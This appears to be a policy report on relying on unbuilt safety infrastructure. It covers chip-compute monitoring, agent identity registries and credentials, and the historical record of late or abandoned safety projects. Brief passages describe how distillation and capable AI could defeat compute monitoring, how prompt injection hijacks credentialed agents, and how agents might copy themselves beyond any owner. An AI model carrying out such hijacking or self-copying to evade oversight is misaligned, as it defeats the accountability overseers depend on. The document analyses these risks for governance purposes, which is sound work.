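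Thresholds based on training compute also don't count the compute used for inference (running a finished model), though many models give better answers if they compute for longer on each question. Somebody who has the weights of a dangerous model may need only a few chips to run it, far too few for any proposed monitoring to detect. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to the use of thousands of chips for several months.

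Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer skip some of the compute-heavy work, so a chip monitor detects only the smaller training run at the end. The stronger model's owner is better placed to notice, because the developer has to send that model many queries. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

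More capable AI may also make monitoring easier to defeat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that withstand highly capable AI adversaries. That concern has grown now that models are finding thousands of security flaws.

### The case for watching chips anyway

Supporters can accept most of these limits. The most capable new models still take enormous numbers of chips, so monitoring only the largest sites would still cover the developers most likely to create a new danger. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it usually lets a developer follow the leaders rather than overtake them. On this view, compute monitoring delays the spread of a dangerous ability after it first appears.

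Combining layers of monitoring would help. If three independent methods each caught half of all violations, together they would catch 87.5% ($1 - 0.5^3$). Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", which seems reasonable when a company is hiding work from its own government. But a government hiding its own project controls the building, the staff and the local police, so whatever defeats one layer is more likely to defeat the others.

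Security and privacy objections apply more to some layers than to others. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use, and that a location check adds little to that data. This is a fair answer for a feature that only reports, but it doesn't cover one that can disable a chip. Reuters described a rule Foster once planned that would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action. They also worry that checks on what chips have run could expose trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever does the checking.

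Supporters say that location checks would let the United States approve more chip exports, because officials could see where the chips went. But in July, Beijing denounced the three US bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The supporters may be right about buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf, but the same package would stop Chinese buyers from buying the best chips at all.

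China matters to the developer's argument because it is one of the few places where somebody could use the published methods on a large scale. Export controls can limit how many American chips get there, but they don't give the US government the right to inspect Chinese data centres, and they encourage China to make its own chips, which would have no American location check. Only an agreement that China joined could cover those chips, and the two governments would first have to settle on monitoring devices that both trust.

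## Can agent identity registries be relied on yet?

An agent identity registry is a shared record that lets others check which AI agent they are dealing with and who is responsible for it. As of December 2026, no such registry covers agents in general. Some companies can identify their own agents, and card networks have begun to recognise agents that make payments. But website operators usually can't reliably find out who sent an unfamiliar agent.

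An AI agent plans and carries out actions by itself, such as booking a flight or negotiating with a supplier. Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that can act on any website. Some users will use it for fraud, and it will sometimes make expensive mistakes. The developer argues that these harms are tolerable because anyone who deals with the agent can identify it, trace it to a responsible person and block it. The developer can give its own agent an identifier, but it can't make websites check for one or require identifiers for agents that other people build.

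### What an agent's identity consists of

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three pieces of infrastructure that would support this argument. One is *identity binding*, which confirms who a person or company is and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. It works rather like a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a register.

*Certification* means that somebody vouches for facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval, or how it handles sensitive information. Chan and colleagues want certificates to cover only what an examiner can feasibly know, which would probably exclude a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule.

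An *agent identifier* distinguishes one running instance of an agent from the others. The same model can work for thousands of users at once, and a website may need to block one instance without blocking the rest. An identifier could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, which would help investigators if the agent had split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces.

Existing tools do some of what an agent identity registry would do. A login token identifies an agent's user to a single service, so it can't show a shop that a visiting agent has cheated another shop. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one.

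Chan and colleagues point out that agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them. In this respect they resemble vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radios, which offered little to the first buyer. A tool for undoing an agent's mistakes, by contrast, helps even the first company that installs it.

### A shop checks an unfamiliar agent

Suppose Maria asks her agent to buy a laptop for at most $900, and the agent chooses a shop it has never dealt with. A careful shop would want five records before accepting the order.

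| Record | What the shop learns | Who would issue it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | This is one particular agent, with its own cryptographic key | The company that runs the agent, or a public registry |
| Identity binding | A real person answers for the agent | A bank, government or other body that has checked Maria's documents |
| Mandate | The agent may spend up to $900 on a laptop | Maria, through a service that records her consent |
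| Certificate | The agent asks a human before spending more than $500 | An independent auditor |
| Status record | The other four records are still valid | Each issuer, for its own records |

The shop sends the agent a random number, which the agent signs with its secret key. If the signature matches the public key in the identifier record, the agent holds the secret key and has not just copied somebody else's identifier. The shop then checks the issuers' signatures on the other records and whether any issuer has withdrawn a record.

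These checks can all succeed even if the shop has never heard of the issuers, but then they prove very little. A fraudster could set up an official-sounding company and sign a flawless record for a person who doesn't exist. The shop needs a list of issuers it has good reason to trust, much as a web browser comes with a list of organisations whose certificates it accepts.

The records can also go out of date during a deal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent negotiates over several days, the company notices a mistake and cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The seller did nothing wrong, and the buyer's best recourse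 is the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented the problem, provided the buyer's and seller's systems could exchange the result.

### Identity inside one company

A company can identify its own agents much more easily than strangers can, because it issues the credentials, runs the systems that check them, and can cancel a credential at any time.

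Most of the US government's technical work so far concerns this setting. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used security guidance. The project might cover agents that help office staff, analyse security data or develop software. External agents from untrusted sources "will not be addressed under this initial effort", though later rounds could cover agents that deal with the public.

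The questions in the paper suggest that this work is at an early stage. NIST asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, what information its identity must include, and how it could prove its authority to take a specific action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session on 10 November about NIST's next steps.

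NIST also began a series of posts on agent identity. On 27 August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. Two months later, Booth (2026) discussed principles for building these systems in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Good principles could make separate systems more compatible, but a shared system would still need an organisation to run it.

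Identity technology for use inside a company is fairly mature. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) rated ten standards, regulations and guidelines in April and found only one, the WIMSE/SPIFFE approach, ready for production. In this approach, a service inspects a running program and its machine before issuing a short-lived credential. The payments company Block already uses it. But it covers only the program's identity, and other systems have to determine what the program is allowed to do.

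Many companies haven't reached even this point. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key and one deletes a customer's records, nobody can tell from the key which one did it. On average, organisations monitored or secured only 47.1% of their agents. Gravitee sells management software to such organisations, so it has an interest in finding a shortfall, but the figures are so far from full coverage that a modest bias wouldn't change the conclusion.

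Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Federal agencies answer to one president and can follow one set of rules, whereas websites and agents that meet on the internet have no such authority above them.

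### Identity inside a payment network

Organisations that join a common scheme fall between these two settings. They don't control one another, but they have agreed to rules and usually have somewhere to take a dispute.

Card payments are the best working example of agent identification. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that it lets some customers of two large banks authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop, the shop's bank and the customer's bank can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched comparable services around the same time.

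Maria's laptop purchase could work reasonably well under such a scheme. Her bank knows who she is, the shop already has a relationship with the card network, and both know what happens if she disputes the charge. That sale, at least, wouldn't need a new worldwide registry.

However, the protection covers only payments. An agent doesn't need a card to send fraudulent emails, copy a website's contents or look for security flaws. A fraudster can also bypass the scheme by having an agent enter a stolen card on a shop's ordinary checkout page. A developer who can name the participating shops and banks can rely on the scheme, but only for purchases that go through them.

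### Competing standards for strangers

Several standards bodies are working on parts of the problem of identifying unfamiliar agents. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has standards for decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials. These let a person, company or agent keep signed records in a digital wallet and present them to whoever asks, without involving a central identity provider in each check.

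The Decentralized Identity Foundation took over the MCP-I specification in March 2026. MCP-I extends portable credentials to agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a popular way to connect agents to tools and data. AIMS, an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), tries to combine existing standards into a complete system for agents. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it, its security section still read "TODO Security".

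At present an agent may reuse its user's token, which makes its actions look like the user's own. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains common login standards, is working on tokens that name the user and the agent separately. In a March reply to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between what people and agents expect of identity systems and what organisations have implemented.

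Under Google's lighter Agent2Agent protocol, an agent's operator publishes an "Agent Card" that lists the agent's name, skills and login requirements. The operator may sign the card to protect it from tampering, but nobody else checks that the contents are true. In Maria's case, the card would help the shop's software communicate with her agent but would give the shop little reason to trust it.

Identity companies are building products to meet the same needs. The company Indicio proposes giving agents verifiable credentials that record their identity and delegated authority (Singal, 2026, *Who verifies the verifier?*). *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists the legal-entity identifier foundation GLEIF, the login-standards group FIDO and the biometrics company iProov among those working on ways to verify agents or secure human approval.

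So much activity makes progress likely, but it could also divide the market. Otsuka and colleagues found that existing products use incompatible credential formats and trust different issuers. A shop can't verify an agent with a valid credential if the shop's software can't read the format. American carmakers faced a similar problem when part of the industry turned to a second radio standard. Software is much cheaper to update than a car, so one program could support several formats, but the shop would still need to know which issuers to trust.

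### Nobody to issue the credentials

Reid and colleagues find that no party may have the standing to issue identities across the open internet. Commercial platforms can identify the agents they host, but have no incentive to identify agents they don't control. People who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, quickly became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub, so this problem already affects more than a few hobbyists.

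Let's Encrypt helped solve a similar problem with secure web connections by giving website owners free certificates through an automated service. Reid and colleagues know of no equivalent for agents and no organisation with both the standing and the funding to create one. They suggest a government-funded standards body may be best placed to try, but none has taken on the task.

Even a free identity service for agents would be harder to run than Let's Encrypt, which can check automatically whether an applicant controls a website. To establish who answers for an agent, somebody has to confirm the identity of a real person or company and that this party accepts responsibility. Cheap automated identifiers would therefore be easier to supply than the identity bindings the safety argument depends on.

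Bans are easy to evade when agent identifiers aren't tied to the agents' owners. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one for every 88. If a website blocks one of those agents, its owner may have dozens more. One person can also make a dishonest agent look popular by having their other agents praise it.

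Withdrawing a bad credential is also difficult. No central provider is in touch with every website that might check a credential, so nobody can reliably tell them all that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly instead. If a credential lasts a day, a website may accept a stolen one for almost a day after the theft. If it lasts five minutes, each agent must renew it 288 times a day, which for a million agents is about 3,300 renewals every second. Reid and colleagues add that frequent renewal is poorly suited to long-running agents.

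### What a valid credential cannot show

Even if the issuer problem were solved and every agent had a valid credential, an attacker could still take control of an honest agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, a technique called *prompt injection*. The agent's key and credentials would remain genuine while it followed the attacker's instructions. Identity binding would then lead the victim to the agent's owner, who may also be a victim of the attack.

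Delegation makes it harder to find the responsible person. Maria's agent might ask a price-comparison agent for help, and that agent might hire a third. Each should receive no more authority than the one before, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove which human authorised an action three or four steps down the chain. They also found no common standard that would let the companies involved match their records afterwards.

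Another difficulty is that someone can run many instances of an agent at once, all presenting the same credential. Secure hardware can make copying harder by tying a credential to a particular protected environment, but Otsuka and colleagues don't regard the problem as solved.

A website can infer very little from a missing identifier, just as a viewer can infer very little from a missing label on a video. Even if the website requires credentials on a page built for agents, an undeclared agent can use the page meant for people, and tests that try to tell humans from machines become less reliable as agents improve. Chan and colleagues suggest that faster or simpler access could persuade agents to use a separate channel. That might attract most honest users, but a fraudster would have good reason to keep using the human page.

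A registry would still deter some misuse. A person who has linked their real name to an agent has more to lose by using it for fraud, and a victim could use the registry to start tracing the owner. But the safety argument was that websites could shut out any dangerous agent, and the owners of the most dangerous agents have the least reason to register.

### Proposals to register agents by law

Legislation could change these incentives. Licence plates work because the state issues them, the law requires them and the police can stop a car that lacks one. A website could refuse unregistered agents much more confidently if honest users were legally required to register theirs.

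*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent legal registry that would record each AI system as a legal object attached to one or more identified people or companies. Software would check an agent's acts against the contracts and laws that apply to them, and a responsible party could withdraw the agent's authority. The paper also argues that organisations should admit only registered agents.

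The case for agent identity registries is that current protocols don't establish legal responsibility. They can show that an agent exists and that its credentials allow it to open a database, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the right to grant it access. If an employee's agent bought a laptop with her employer's money, for example, the shop might see a valid token and still not know whether the employer had agreed to the purchase.

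The proposal, published in November 2026, lists legislation, the technical protocol and who would govern the registry among its open questions. It also acknowledges that criminals and foreign operators could ignore the registry. Blycha and colleagues warn that agents may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A self-copying agent would have no owner to apply for its credential.

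Existing laws cover much less. In their April review, Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity in the United States and no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents. China keeps an official record of each registered public-facing generative AI service, but one service may run a huge number of agents. Singapore's cybersecurity agency tells organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, which mainly helps each organisation with its own systems. The European Union's digital identity wallets could eventually help people prove that they are responsible for an agent, though the underlying law was written for citizens.

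### Privacy and gatekeeping

An identity check at every website could make it much harder to use the internet anonymously. Chan and colleagues warn that this could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers might also use leaked records to learn which agents handle large sums and which websites they visit, then plant malicious instructions on those sites.

Supporters can reply that a website can confirm somebody is responsible for an agent without receiving that person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold Maria's name and release it only under set conditions, such as a legal claim. Internet providers already hold customer information that they can share in a criminal investigation. A *zero-knowledge proof* could go further and let her agent prove that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential's contents.

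This is a good answer to the worry that every shop would learn Maria's name, but it requires another trusted institution and rules on who may ask it for a name. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that even if each proof hides the credential, a log of when an agent proved its identity, and to whom, can reveal a lot about its owner. Investigators want to connect those events, but connecting them compromises the owner's privacy.

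Strict checks could also exclude honest people, such as a volunteer who maintains an open-source agent and, unlike a large company, may not be able to pay staff to manage its credentials. Otsuka and colleagues expect some of those excluded to move to unofficial channels with no logging, which would make the remaining agents harder to supervise.

Certifiers may also do their job badly. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks. Another study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had more use for a seal. An agent certificate could mislead a shop in the same way.

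One compromise is to require strong proof of identity only when the stakes are high. An online shop could let any agent browse but require an identity binding at checkout. This would protect anonymous research and keep most small developers in the market, but it would not address harms that don't involve a purchase, such as overloading the site or searching it for weaknesses.

### Where agent identity stands

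On the four-step scale, agent identity is partly deployed inside companies and in some payment networks. For use between strangers, the W3C has specified credential formats, but a general registry is only proposed. There is no agreement on who would issue identities, who would pay for the checks or who could cancel a credential everywhere.

A developer can already rely on identity checks that it runs itself or that named partners have tested with its agent. To rely on the same protection across the internet, it would need a credential issuer that most websites accept and evidence that those websites reject agents without a credential.

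## How often does safety infrastructure fail to arrive, and why?

No published study appears to have measured how often promised safety infrastructure arrives, but a small comparison of eight projects suggests that it usually arrives late, if at all. Each project had a public target date and needed many independent parties to take part. One arrived on time, four arrived between six months and 17 years late, one still falls well short of full coverage, and two never arrived. Neither of those two was ever subject to a binding requirement.

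### What researchers have counted

The closest research is about internet protocols, the shared rules that let computers exchange data. *Characterising the IETF through the lens of RFC deployment* (2021) uses 8,711 standards documents and 2.4 million emails to model which protocols people adopt. It finds that protocols have become more complex and slower to standardise. For a review published by the RFC Editor, which issues these documents, the authors behind a random sample of 20 documents from 2018 were asked whether anyone had implemented them.

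Random sampling helps avoid counting only the famous cases. But most internet protocols have little to do with safety, and their designers rarely promise that a given share of the world will use them by a given year. *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* notes that many protocols have failed despite a sound design and a clear purpose, and this one observation does apply to safety infrastructure.

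In a preliminary analysis, Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin (2015, *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?*) found that compatibility with older systems was key to the success of extensions and new versions of existing protocols, but not of entirely new ones. A signed record inside an ordinary image file is closer to an extension, because old software can still open the picture. A registry of AI agents would be new, so the history of extensions may be little help in predicting whether it would succeed.

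### Eight projects with a date and three without

The comparison includes only safety or security infrastructure projects that had a public target date and needed many independent parties to adopt them. The planned US nuclear waste repository doesn't qualify, for example, because a single federal department was responsible for building it.

A project is "on time" if it reached its backers' coverage target by the first date they gave, and "late" if it reached the target after that. It is "partial" if it is in real use but still well short of the target, and "abandoned" if its backers gave up. The count excludes three well-known internet security projects because they never had a target date for covering the whole internet, but they are useful for studying the causes of delay.

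| Infrastructure | First date set | What happened | Latest coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B, US (aircraft broadcast their position) | January 2020 | Requirement began on that date | Aircraft in most controlled airspace, except some military flights | On time |
| Certificate Transparency (public logs expose false website certificates) | October 2017 | Chrome began enforcing it in April 2018 | Nearly all new website certificates | Late |
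| eCall, EU (cars call for help after a crash) | October 2015 | Requirement began in March 2018 | All newly approved types of car and van | Late |
| Positive train control, US (brakes a train before a collision) | End of 2015 | Railways finished in December 2020 | All 57,536 required route miles | Late |
| REAL ID, US (stricter identity cards) | 2008 | Airports began requiring it in May 2025 | 95–99% of air travellers show it or another accepted document | Late |
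| STIR/SHAKEN, US (phone companies vouch for the caller's number) | June 2021 | Large carriers sign calls, but many signatures get lost | About 47.5% of calls arrive signed | Partial |
| Do Not Track (browsers ask websites not to track the user) | End of 2012 | Standards group closed in January 2019 | Very few websites | Abandoned |
| V2V, US | All new cars by 2023 | Regulator withdrew the proposal in November 2023 | Hardly any cars | Abandoned |
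| HTTPS (encrypts web traffic) | None | Standard published in 2000 | Over 95% of web traffic | Widespread |
| RPKI (shows which network may announce an internet address) | None | Deployment began in 2011 | 60.3% of routes valid | Partial |
| DNSSEC (signs the internet's address book) | None | Top level signed in 2010 | 7% of domains signed | Partial |

Some of these results depend on the starting date chosen. ETSC's *eCall delayed until 2017* reports that the European Commission first proposed to have the whole eCall system in place by October 2015, and that pressure from manufacturers delayed it. But according to the regulation that required it, eCall had been a principal aim of the European Union since 2003. The requirement, which began on 31 March 2018, applied only to new types of vehicle, so carmakers could keep selling already approved models without eCall.

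STIR/SHAKEN is the hardest case to classify. The FCC told large carriers to start signing calls on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, and carriers could comply while most calls still arrived unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that the share of calls still signed on arrival was the highest the company had seen. Only 33.8% had the top grade, for which the caller's carrier confirms both who the customer is and that the customer may use the number.

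The table may overstate the success of REAL ID and ADS-B. The REAL ID figure, from Biometric Update's *TSA says new ConfirmID system boosts REAL ID use at airports*, includes people who showed a passport instead. ADS-B arrived on schedule, but the Army helicopter that collided with an airliner near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, was not using it to broadcast its position.

One success in eight is weak evidence of how often such projects arrive on time. Even if the eight projects were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true on-time rate would run from under 1% to about 53%. The sample also isn't random, since the projects are well known and mostly American, and several are famous because they took so long. It's unclear which way this selection biases the result, because it's easy to miss both projects that died soon after a press release and dull standards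 that everyone adopted on schedule.

A project with a public date has already got further than most proposals. A general registry of AI agents has no date, and no organisation has agreed to run it, so its prospects are probably worse than the record of these eight projects suggests.

### What happens to large projects in general

Much better data exist on large projects of other kinds, thanks mainly to Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, describe a database of more than 16,000 projects, and compare costs for 11,011 of them. They divide the actual cost by the estimate at the time of the final decision to invest, after removing inflation. Five of their 23 project types show the range:

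| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the pattern to modularity. A solar farm repeats the same panel thousands of times, while a nuclear waste store is usually one of a kind. They suspect that their sample makes the industry as a whole look better than it is, because organisations that keep good records and agree to share them tend to be better run.

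A forecast based on the typical IT project misses much of the risk, because a minority of projects overrun by far more than the average. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average cost overrun of 27% in an earlier sample of 1,471 IT projects. But one in six of those projects went over budget by 200% and over schedule by almost 70%, on average.

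A safety case that relies on unbuilt infrastructure depends more on whether the infrastructure arrives on time and delivers the expected benefits than on whether it stays on budget. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner write that nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% do both and also deliver the expected benefits. The 0.5% figure excludes projects that were on time and fully effective but went slightly over budget, so these figures don't show how many projects were on time and effective regardless of cost.

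Other researchers dispute how bad the record is. Chapman, in *Revisiting Project Delivery Performance*, found that Swedish road and rail projects typically kept to their budgets and proved economically worthwhile. *On cost, Over time* (Chapman, 2025) extends this finding to Scandinavian transport projects, but reports that they ran late. A safety case that needed such a project by the promised date would still have lacked it.

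Flyvbjerg's cost data also leave out the kind of failure that ended V2V. They cover the period from the decision to invest until the project goes into use, so a project that never gets a final decision has no overrun to record. Most of these projects, such as bridges, also have an owner who can order the work, whereas a signing system for phone calls is useful only after hundreds of other companies have installed it.

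### Forecasting from comparable projects

Flyvbjerg uses such data mainly for *reference-class forecasting*, which predicts how a project will turn out from the outcomes of similar projects rather than from its own plan. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps. The forecaster picks a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out the spread of outcomes in that class, and places the new project within that spread. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

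Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that it would take 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken, he said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

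The expert knew all this when he wrote down his estimate, but he was thinking about the details of his project. Both forecasts of V2V coverage likewise focused on the details and assumed there would be a mandate.

Of the eight dated projects above, two had arrived within a year of their first date, three within three years, and four within five. If a developer's safety case needs a system that a government has promised by the end of 2028, then on that record the developer would start from about a one in four chance that it arrives by the end of 2029 and an even chance by the end of 2033. The developer would then adjust for details of the project, such as whether a final rule exists and who pays for the system.

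These estimates are very rough starting points because they rest on only eight cases, and reclassifying a single project would change them noticeably. Flyvbjerg also accepts that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. But a developer who rejects these eight cases as too different should name a better set of precedents. Relying on the promised date instead means assuming the project will be on time, and only one of the eight was.

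### Waiting for everyone else

The most familiar explanation for slow adoption is that nobody gains by going first. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, explains that if a party's benefits exceed its costs only after many others have joined, its natural incentive is to wait.

RPKI shows the strength and limits of this incentive. Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can send traffic to the wrong place. With RPKI, the holder of an address registers which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the register. *SoK* (2024) describes a circular problem in which operators hold back because few others use RPKI, which keeps it rare.

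Yet coverage grew from about 14% of routes worldwide in 2019 to 51% in 2025, measured by the share that were valid, according to LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. LACNIC's figures count the older and more common type of address. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) put the share at 60.3% early this year. Gorman (2026), in *Routing Security Update*, credits years of education and some service providers' decision to require coverage.

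That growth is mostly in registering addresses, the easier half of the job. Registration is fairly simple and protects the operator's own traffic. Rejecting false announcements mainly protects other people's traffic, and a mistake in the register can cut off an operator's own customers. By APNIC's measure, only 26.6% of the internet rejects them. *RPKI* (2024) found that networks were still running these checks in a test mode that lets traffic through when something fails. A safety case that quoted the 60% figure would overstate the protection, because that figure counts registrations and most of the internet does not reject false announcements.

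DNSSEC is only partly deployed. It uses digital signatures to let a computer confirm that it has received the true address for a website name. CircleID, citing APNIC, reports that in 2025 about 36% of users' lookups went through a system that checks these signatures, but only 7% of domains had one.

HTTPS seems to support the early-adopter explanation, since a shop that encrypts its website protects its customers at once, even if no other site does. Qrator's *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026) contrasts its success with that of DNSSEC, which is about the same age. But an early benefit was not enough by itself. In 2017, seventeen years after the standard was published, half of the most popular websites still did not use HTTPS by default, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026). The certificates cost money and were notoriously hard to install, and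 websites lost very little by going without them.

### Two standards, two agencies

Rival standards contributed to V2V's failure, but other projects have survived them. ADS-B in the United States also uses two kinds of radio that can't receive each other directly, one mostly for airliners and the other for small aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration allowed both and had its ground stations rebroadcast messages from one to the other. DNSSEC had no serious rival for the same job and still reached few domains. A second standard seems to make a project fail mainly when nobody has the authority to choose between the two or the money to connect them.

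Split authority did more damage. The agency that wanted vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication in cars could not stop another agency from reassigning the radio spectrum it needed. DNSSEC has a milder version of the problem. Several national domains, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, have automated part of the signing process. But according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), .com can't follow without approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. There are 159.4 million .com names, or 42% of all domains worldwide.

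eCall had to overcome divided responsibilities too. CEPT's *The eCall numbering challenge* describes separate rules for the cars, the emergency call centres and the mobile networks. A car that dials a call centre without the equipment to read its location gains little from the new system. The European Union could legislate for all three, which took years but left no agency free to take away a part that the others needed.

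### Who runs it and who pays

Infrastructure that serves everyone often has no obvious owner, and several of the successes began to spread once somebody took on the running costs. Let's Encrypt began doing this for website certificates in 2015. The FAA paid a contractor to build and operate the ground stations for ADS-B. Pilots of small planes who bought a suitable receiver also got free weather and traffic information, which gave them a reason to adopt ADS-B early.

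Small payments can also help DNSSEC spread. CircleID (2023) reports that about 60% of Dutch domain names were signed by early 2023, apparently because of incentives that included money. The Czech, Norwegian and Swedish domains had also passed 50%. In .com the share was under 10% with the same technology, which is good evidence that the obstacle was economic.

Thaler adds that a transition often needs an organisation to coordinate it, especially among competitors. An internet provider that switches to a new system alone may annoy some customers and lose them to a rival. For the 2012 launch of IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, the Internet Society persuaded competing companies to switch at the same time. That made the launch a success, although IPv6 still serves only about half of internet users, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

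### Deadlines that cost something

Every project in the table that had a date and arrived also had an enforceable requirement. An aircraft without ADS-B can't normally enter the busiest airspace, and a European carmaker can't get approval for a new model without eCall. Do Not Track had only a promise from the American online advertising industry, made in February 2012, to honour the browser setting within about nine months. Then Microsoft decided to switch the setting on by default in its next browser, advertisers refused to treat that as the user's choice, and nobody could make them comply.

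A similar signal backed by law has since fared better. Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, also tells websites about a user's wishes through the browser, and California treats it as a valid request not to sell personal data. In 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after the state accused it of ignoring such requests, among other failings. The technology is so similar that the difference in companies' incentives must come largely from the law, though this doesn't show that most websites obey Global Privacy Control.

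Railways missed their first deadline for installing positive train control by five years, even though the law required it. American accident investigators had recommended the technology for years and counted more than 150 crashes since 1969 that it could have prevented. Congress did not mandate it until 2008, after a head-on collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, according to the Omaha Daily Record's *Major Railroad Safety Technology Installed By Deadline*. By 2015, most railways did not expect to meet the deadline at the end of that year, according to *Positive Train Control*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

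Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. GAO noted that the regulator had no power to extend the deadline beyond that. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was working on every required mile.

The government postponed REAL ID far more often. Congress passed the law in 2005 in response to the September 11 attacks, but enforcement didn't begin until May 2025. All the states now issue compliant cards (NBAA, 2026). The Transportation Security Administration attributes a sharp rise in compliance to a $45 fee for travellers without accepted identification, which began in February 2026. But Fortune (2025) reported 94% compliance before the fee began, so the fee can have added at most six percentage points. Requiring the card at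 airports probably raised compliance more than the fee did.

Mandated infrastructure may arrive more often partly because governments prefer to mandate things that already look feasible. Mandates also fail. In the 1980s, the European Community and major computer makers backed a set of networking standards called OSI, and the US and European governments pressed for its use. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the standards grew so complex that it was hard to get products from different makers to work together. By the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees were organising their work by email over the rival system, TCP/IP, which had become the basis of the internet.

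A mandate can also leave out equipment that the system depends on. STIR/SHAKEN signatures are lost when a call crosses older equipment that isn't based on internet technology, and TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) gives this as the reason that a low share of them arrive. The largest American carriers signed 85% of the calls they exchanged with one another in 2025, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026). The figure was 17.5% among smaller carriers, whose networks fraudulent callers use to hide. The deadline applied to the technology that carriers were already moving towards, and gave them little reason to replace the old equipment sooner.

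### What browser makers did

No law required Certificate Transparency, but it arrived only six months late because browser makers could enforce it themselves. A certificate confirms a website's identity. In 2011, hackers broke into a Dutch certificate company and issued themselves a false certificate for Google. Google engineers then designed public logs in which anyone could spot such a certificate. In 2016, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates that were not in the logs.

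The companies that sell certificates had no real choice but to comply, since a certificate that Chrome rejects is almost worthless. There were few enough sellers that Google could deal with all of them, and none could gain an advantage by refusing. Google postponed the requirement once to give them more time, and Apple introduced its own version later in 2018.

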